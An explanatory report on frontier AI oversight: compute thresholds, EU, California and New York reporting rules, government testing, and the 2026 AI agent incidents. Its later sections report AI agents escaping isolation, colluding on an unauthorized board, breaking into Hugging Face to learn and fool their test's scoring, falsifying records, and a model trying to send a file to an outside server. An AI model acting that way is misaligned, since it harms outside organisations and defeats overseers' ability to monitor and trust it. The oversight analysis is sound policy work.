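Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the ones it uses are counted.

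Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹³). The calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is nearly ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but just below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training it on 5 percent more data would put it above both.

The threshold for reporting a computing cluster was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40 percent the same number of operations would take about a month.

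The way a rule counts operations also matters. Developers now often follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. If the company in the example used another 5 × 10²⁴ operations on this, the total would rise to 1.01 × 10²⁶. California's law counts both stages. The Commerce Department's proposed rule applied to any single "training run" above 10²⁶, so the company could have argued that it had done two smaller runs.

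### Why compute is a weakening guide to danger

Better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation each year. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and copy much of its skill with little computation. Models increasingly gain ability after training, when users let them work on a problem for longer or run many copies together, which adds nothing to training compute. Biological models are also an exception, as the last section explained.

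A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as chips improve. In September 2024 the Commerce Department thought that 10²⁶ operations exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Several developers have probably passed that threshold since, though they rarely publish how much compute they use.

In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine which developers and models it covers. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

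A company has to reserve hardware before training a model, so it knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies have to answer questions, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The company in the example would know before training ended that its model would reach the threshold, so the Commission could learn of the model well before its release. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing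 systemic risk because of its abilities.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American authority has comparable powers over frontier models in general. But the EU law mainly applies to models on the European market, and a company that used a model only for its own research would generally fall outside it.

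California's SB 53 deals more directly with internal use. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million assesses the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, it must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must do this every three months, unless it sets another "reasonable schedule". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

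A developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody faces imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. One category requires no injury, but it applies only when a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, hurt nobody and caused modest damage.

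California does not require a company to announce that it has started training. Large developers must publish a risk summary when they release a model, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the public will get a yearly report with anonymized totals. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, mentions only large developers.

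The law also protects some whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company need not report a substantial danger in itself to the emergency office, so an employee's report may be the only way the state learns of it. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It does not cover outside evaluators, and it might not cover an engineer who noticed a problem while training a model.

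New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version uses California's definition of covered models and drops an earlier test based on training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register with the office and pay fees to support it.

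New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* describes this period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, whereas California's 15 days start at discovery. On that wording, a company that investigated for a month before deciding that an incident had occurred could meet New York's deadline but miss California's. New York officials may pass reports to other government bodies and will publish a yearly report from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

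| | Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule (revoked) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Notice of a model | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | Public report by the time of release | Developer registers with the state |
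| Incident reports | No separate duty | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Internal use | Covered from the planning stage | Mostly outside the law | Covered through risk summaries and incident reports | Probably covered for incidents, but needs checking against the statute |

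Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. State laws already differ, so developers will need to check separately who receives reports under SB 315, what the deadlines are and how it treats internal use. New York may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, and California's law allows the same. Neither state can make much use of that option until the federal government has a suitable standard.

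### Voluntary access for government testers

The federal government's main civilian testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the agency that will also test DNA suppliers. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with NIST to give the center access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require test results to be made public and did not cover every frontier developer.

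Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with the companies. It has a large technical staff and publishes some of its findings, but no law requires companies to give it access to their models. Both institutes can find abilities a company has missed or played down. However, they test the version the company supplies, for as long as the company allows, and may never see a model the company keeps for its own use.

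In June 2026, President Trump set up a second American channel with Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cyberattacks. Under the order, security agencies led by the National Security Agency design classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developers of those models may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May after reportedly worrying that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026).

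Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out licensing or compulsory approval. A test based on a model's abilities avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but it applies only once the model exists. Because the tests are secret, outsiders may never know which models qualified or which companies declined to take part.

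Participation could also be risky for a company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Even under a voluntary scheme, a developer may reasonably fear that sharing a model early will give officials a reason to intervene.

Companies have begun to offer another kind of access through embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could observe a model during training and internal use, which a short test before release does not cover. How much they reveal will depend on who chooses them, what they may look at, and whether they can warn a government without the company's permission. By early December there was no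 widely reported account of any embedded evaluator's findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and makes sure staff fix any problems.

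The first layer covers training, which most American rules do not. An auditor with full access could learn more than any government tester does now, but the reports go to the board, and none of the four layers provides for sending them to the government. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism, although the president called it "morally binding".

Five days later the president announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. The Justice Department created a task force with a similar name in November, but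 Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraudsters, so it does not focus mainly on developers' own research.

On 3 December 2026, US officials met representatives of SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines for the AI accord. By 31 December the companies are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the same date. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor, though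 the auditor's findings may stay private.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has more power to obtain information. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents in its investigation of several AI companies. Such investigations mainly cover past conduct, and the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it will not necessarily ask what a company plans to train next.

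### What outsiders can work out

Private groups try to fill some of the gaps. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice counted the projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. Its researchers searched publications, websites and other public material, and found 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017 and 72 in 37 countries in 2020. Part of the increase may be due to better searching.

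The counts came closer than any government register to identifying who is trying to build such systems. They included small academic projects that a compute threshold would miss, but they would not include a secret project. A simple total also gives two researchers the same weight as a company with billions of dollars. The institute does not appear to have published a third count, and the field has changed greatly since 2020.

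The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, estimates their training compute, and studies large data centres using satellite images and public records. In 2024 the Commerce Department cited Epoch AI's research when it estimated how many models its rule would cover, so the government was relying partly on an outside group to work out whom to regulate. Epoch AI has far better information about buildings and published models than about what runs inside the buildings. Its compute estimates become much less certain when a developer stops publishing a model's size and training data.

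METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures what models can do. It gives a model software tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Repeating this for successive models shows how fast their abilities are growing, which counting projects or chips cannot show. METR sometimes gets access to models before release, but only if the company cooperates. Its measurements also become unreliable when a model can do nearly all of its tasks, so they are least certain for the most capable models.

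### Should companies have to report research in progress?

None of these groups can force a company to answer questions. California's legislators concluded that voluntary disclosure was too uneven, and that compulsory reports would help the state to "monitor, assess, and respond" when dangerous abilities appear. The main argument for earlier reports, covering models still in training, is that they would give officials more time to act. If officials learned in March that a model due in September might be very good at finding software flaws, they could help hospitals and power companies prepare. They could also compare developers, which no company can do because each sees only its own results.

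Cost is the weakest objection to reporting requirements. The Commerce Department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost very little compared with training one frontier model. Even if it took ten times as long, these companies could easily afford it. The burden would be more serious if several states and the EU each required a different form on a different schedule.

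The need for secrecy is a better reason for caution. The dates, size and purpose of a planned model are valuable to competitors, and the department itself called the information "extremely sensitive". The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of advanced models in federal systems could attract attackers. If it leaked, a register of the models best at designing weapons or breaking into networks, and of how their developers guarded them, would help thieves decide which models to steal and how.

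Officials could reduce this danger, though not remove it, by collecting less. A register could hold the developer's name, the approximate compute, the expected dates and a short summary of test results. It would not need weights, code or training methods, and more detailed evidence could stay at the company for inspectors to read. The federal register of dangerous pathogens already holds sensitive information about hundreds of laboratories, although a leak from it would not let anyone copy the pathogens.

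Opponents also argue that American rules would help foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones, which would not have to report to Washington. This is a serious argument against long delays before release, and it appears to have helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30. It is much weaker against a quarterly notice, because a company can keep training while officials read it. Companies might still fear that a register would be the first step towards licensing. Congress could address that fear by limiting what officials may do with the reports, but officials who learned of a serious danger would then need some other power to act on it.

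A duty to report would also depend on companies answering honestly. Officials could check declared training runs against data centre records and electricity use, since very large runs are hard to hide. Test results are harder to check from outside, and a company that never tested for a dangerous ability could truthfully report that it had found none. An inspector or embedded evaluator would need to be able to ask for tests the company had not run.

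## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who noticed, and when governments were told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer with little human direction.) Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since confirmed other incidents, some of which had happened months earlier. No government is known to have been following the tests, and the reporting laws described in the last section covered very little of what happened.

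### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and getting onto the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers who handled the later stages did not grasp that this was going on. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents' activity crashed an internal system on 4 July. Staff investigated, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The breach followed within days:

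- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped them.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the breach.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers.
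- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The two sides in a later lawsuit describe the discovery differently. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. Both versions are partly right, because OpenAI found the activity in its own systems but needed help from Hugging Face, the victim, to learn what its agents had done outside them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental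 attack*, reached the same conclusion from a talk OpenAI staff gave in August.

OpenAI already had software that might have caught the agents earlier. The company used it to monitor its models' written reasoning during much of their training, but had not switched it on for this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company has improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Still, some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized, and a few refused to join it, so there were signs that even a fairly crude monitor could have detected.

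### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, the same day METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

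The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, which OpenAI had said in July were what they were after. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to fool. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. METR reported that those instructions had allowed only one method of solving each task.

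But OpenAI set the scope of the review, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the warnings in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers therefore could not examine the most important question for oversight, which is who at OpenAI knew what, and when. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarizes the public account of those missed warnings, which comes from OpenAI.

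OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. METR says that every removal important to its conclusions is marked in the text. It also admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future, though it stands by its findings. There was so much material that the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

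Unlike the federal investigators who examine American air crashes, METR's team had no legal right to the evidence and could not decide for itself what to look into. It still learned more about the breach in six days than any government is publicly known to have learned by then.

### How long each incident stayed hidden

The table counts each delay from the start of the event.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
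|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 and 10 days |
| OpenAI agents and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Probably the developer, in a later review | 10 September, when the Australian government was told | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | The developer, in a later review | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
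| Google | May | Unclear; a press report came before the company's confirmation | About 19 September | 16 to 20 weeks |
| OpenAI agent and an outside chatbot | 20 September | The developer, within minutes | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of the news about Hugging Face. Without that news, the cases might have stayed hidden for longer. The Australian case concerns Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It is unclear when OpenAI discovered it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 84 days passed before the company knew.

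No outside evaluator is known to have noticed any of the five incidents first. The closest example is from October, when the AI company Cohere said that a model made by Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The list is almost certainly incomplete. California says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had made 27 of these incidents public by mid-November. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded, and many of the incidents may have been minor. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, the state also claims that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organizations and that most of those cases never became public. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* notes that in September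 the company had promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". That promise is hard to reconcile with the state's figures, unless OpenAI was still working through older cases.

Laboratories often report faster. American institutions have 30 days to tell NIH about most incidents, so a report after 84 days would be nearly two months late if the deadline were counted from the day of the event. In Canada, half of the reports in 2024 arrived within five days. But laboratories can also be slow to notice a problem. The Mayo Clinic's biosafety office took 45 days to learn of an incident there. The Hugging Face case was similar. Most of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection, and it went public a day later, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. A laboratory worker who spills a culture usually knows it, whereas an agent can break into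 a computer with no human watching.

### Which reporting duties applied

Few legal duties clearly applied to the incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Most of the law's incident categories require a death or injury, and the only one that might apply covers models that deceive their developers. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it examined, so a lawyer could argue that this category applied, but the state would also have to show that the deception made a catastrophe more likely. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one anyway.

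New York's law had not yet taken effect. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx says specialists doubt the Act applies to these incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the European market. That argument may be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when OpenAI disclosed the breach, than for the internal model that caused most of the damage. It is unclear whether any Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident sooner.

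As far as is known, no authority has found that a company missed a reporting deadline. But hardly any deadlines clearly applied to the companies, so the lack of such findings is little evidence of how they behaved.

In August OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would address the July failure and would also make OpenAI's competitors bear the cost of monitoring. On 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts on them.

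### What regulators did

Members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley thought it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after it detected the behaviour. He also cited recent warnings about the existential risk of AI, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. By early December the company's answers had not been widely reported.

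The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies became public in September, and an official confirmed it to Reuters on the 30th. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach may not have prompted it. An Australian parliamentary inquiry is examining the Medicare incident. Neither investigation had produced widely reported findings by early December.

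The European Commission considered the companies' voluntary statements inadequate and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their security, outside testing and monitoring. It has not said whether these were simple requests or formal decisions, and it has not announced any breach of the AI Act. The requests were an early use of powers the Commission gained in August.

The strongest government response came from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, issued a subpoena later that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), but no suit against that company is known. The state's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered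 the public*, 2026). In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted letters. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance because the state's AI law was too narrow. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state's request for a court order on how OpenAI tests its models therefore matters more than the fines.

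### The companies' pauses

While officials were asking questions, only the companies stopped any work. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had led the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

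After the 20 September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

There is a good case for relying on developers to do this, because they know what is running and can stop it within minutes, while a regulator would first have to learn that the test existed. These pauses also delayed valuable products, so they were more than symbolic. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

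OpenAI's conduct in June and early July is the best argument against leaving the decision to the company. Its staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June and restarted testing three days after the crash of 4 July. They may have misunderstood the danger, but a company that wants test results has a reason to accept the less worrying explanation. The new rules did not work perfectly either. California says that on 20 September OpenAI's systems detected the problem within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this alert was among the most serious, staff took far longer than the rule allows.

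A developer also decides when its own pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but no outside body has to agree. One company's pause doesn't bind its competitors, so each company has a reason to keep its own pause short. OpenAI has since agreed to give researchers from METR and three other groups access to its internal systems. But Inc. Russia reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material.
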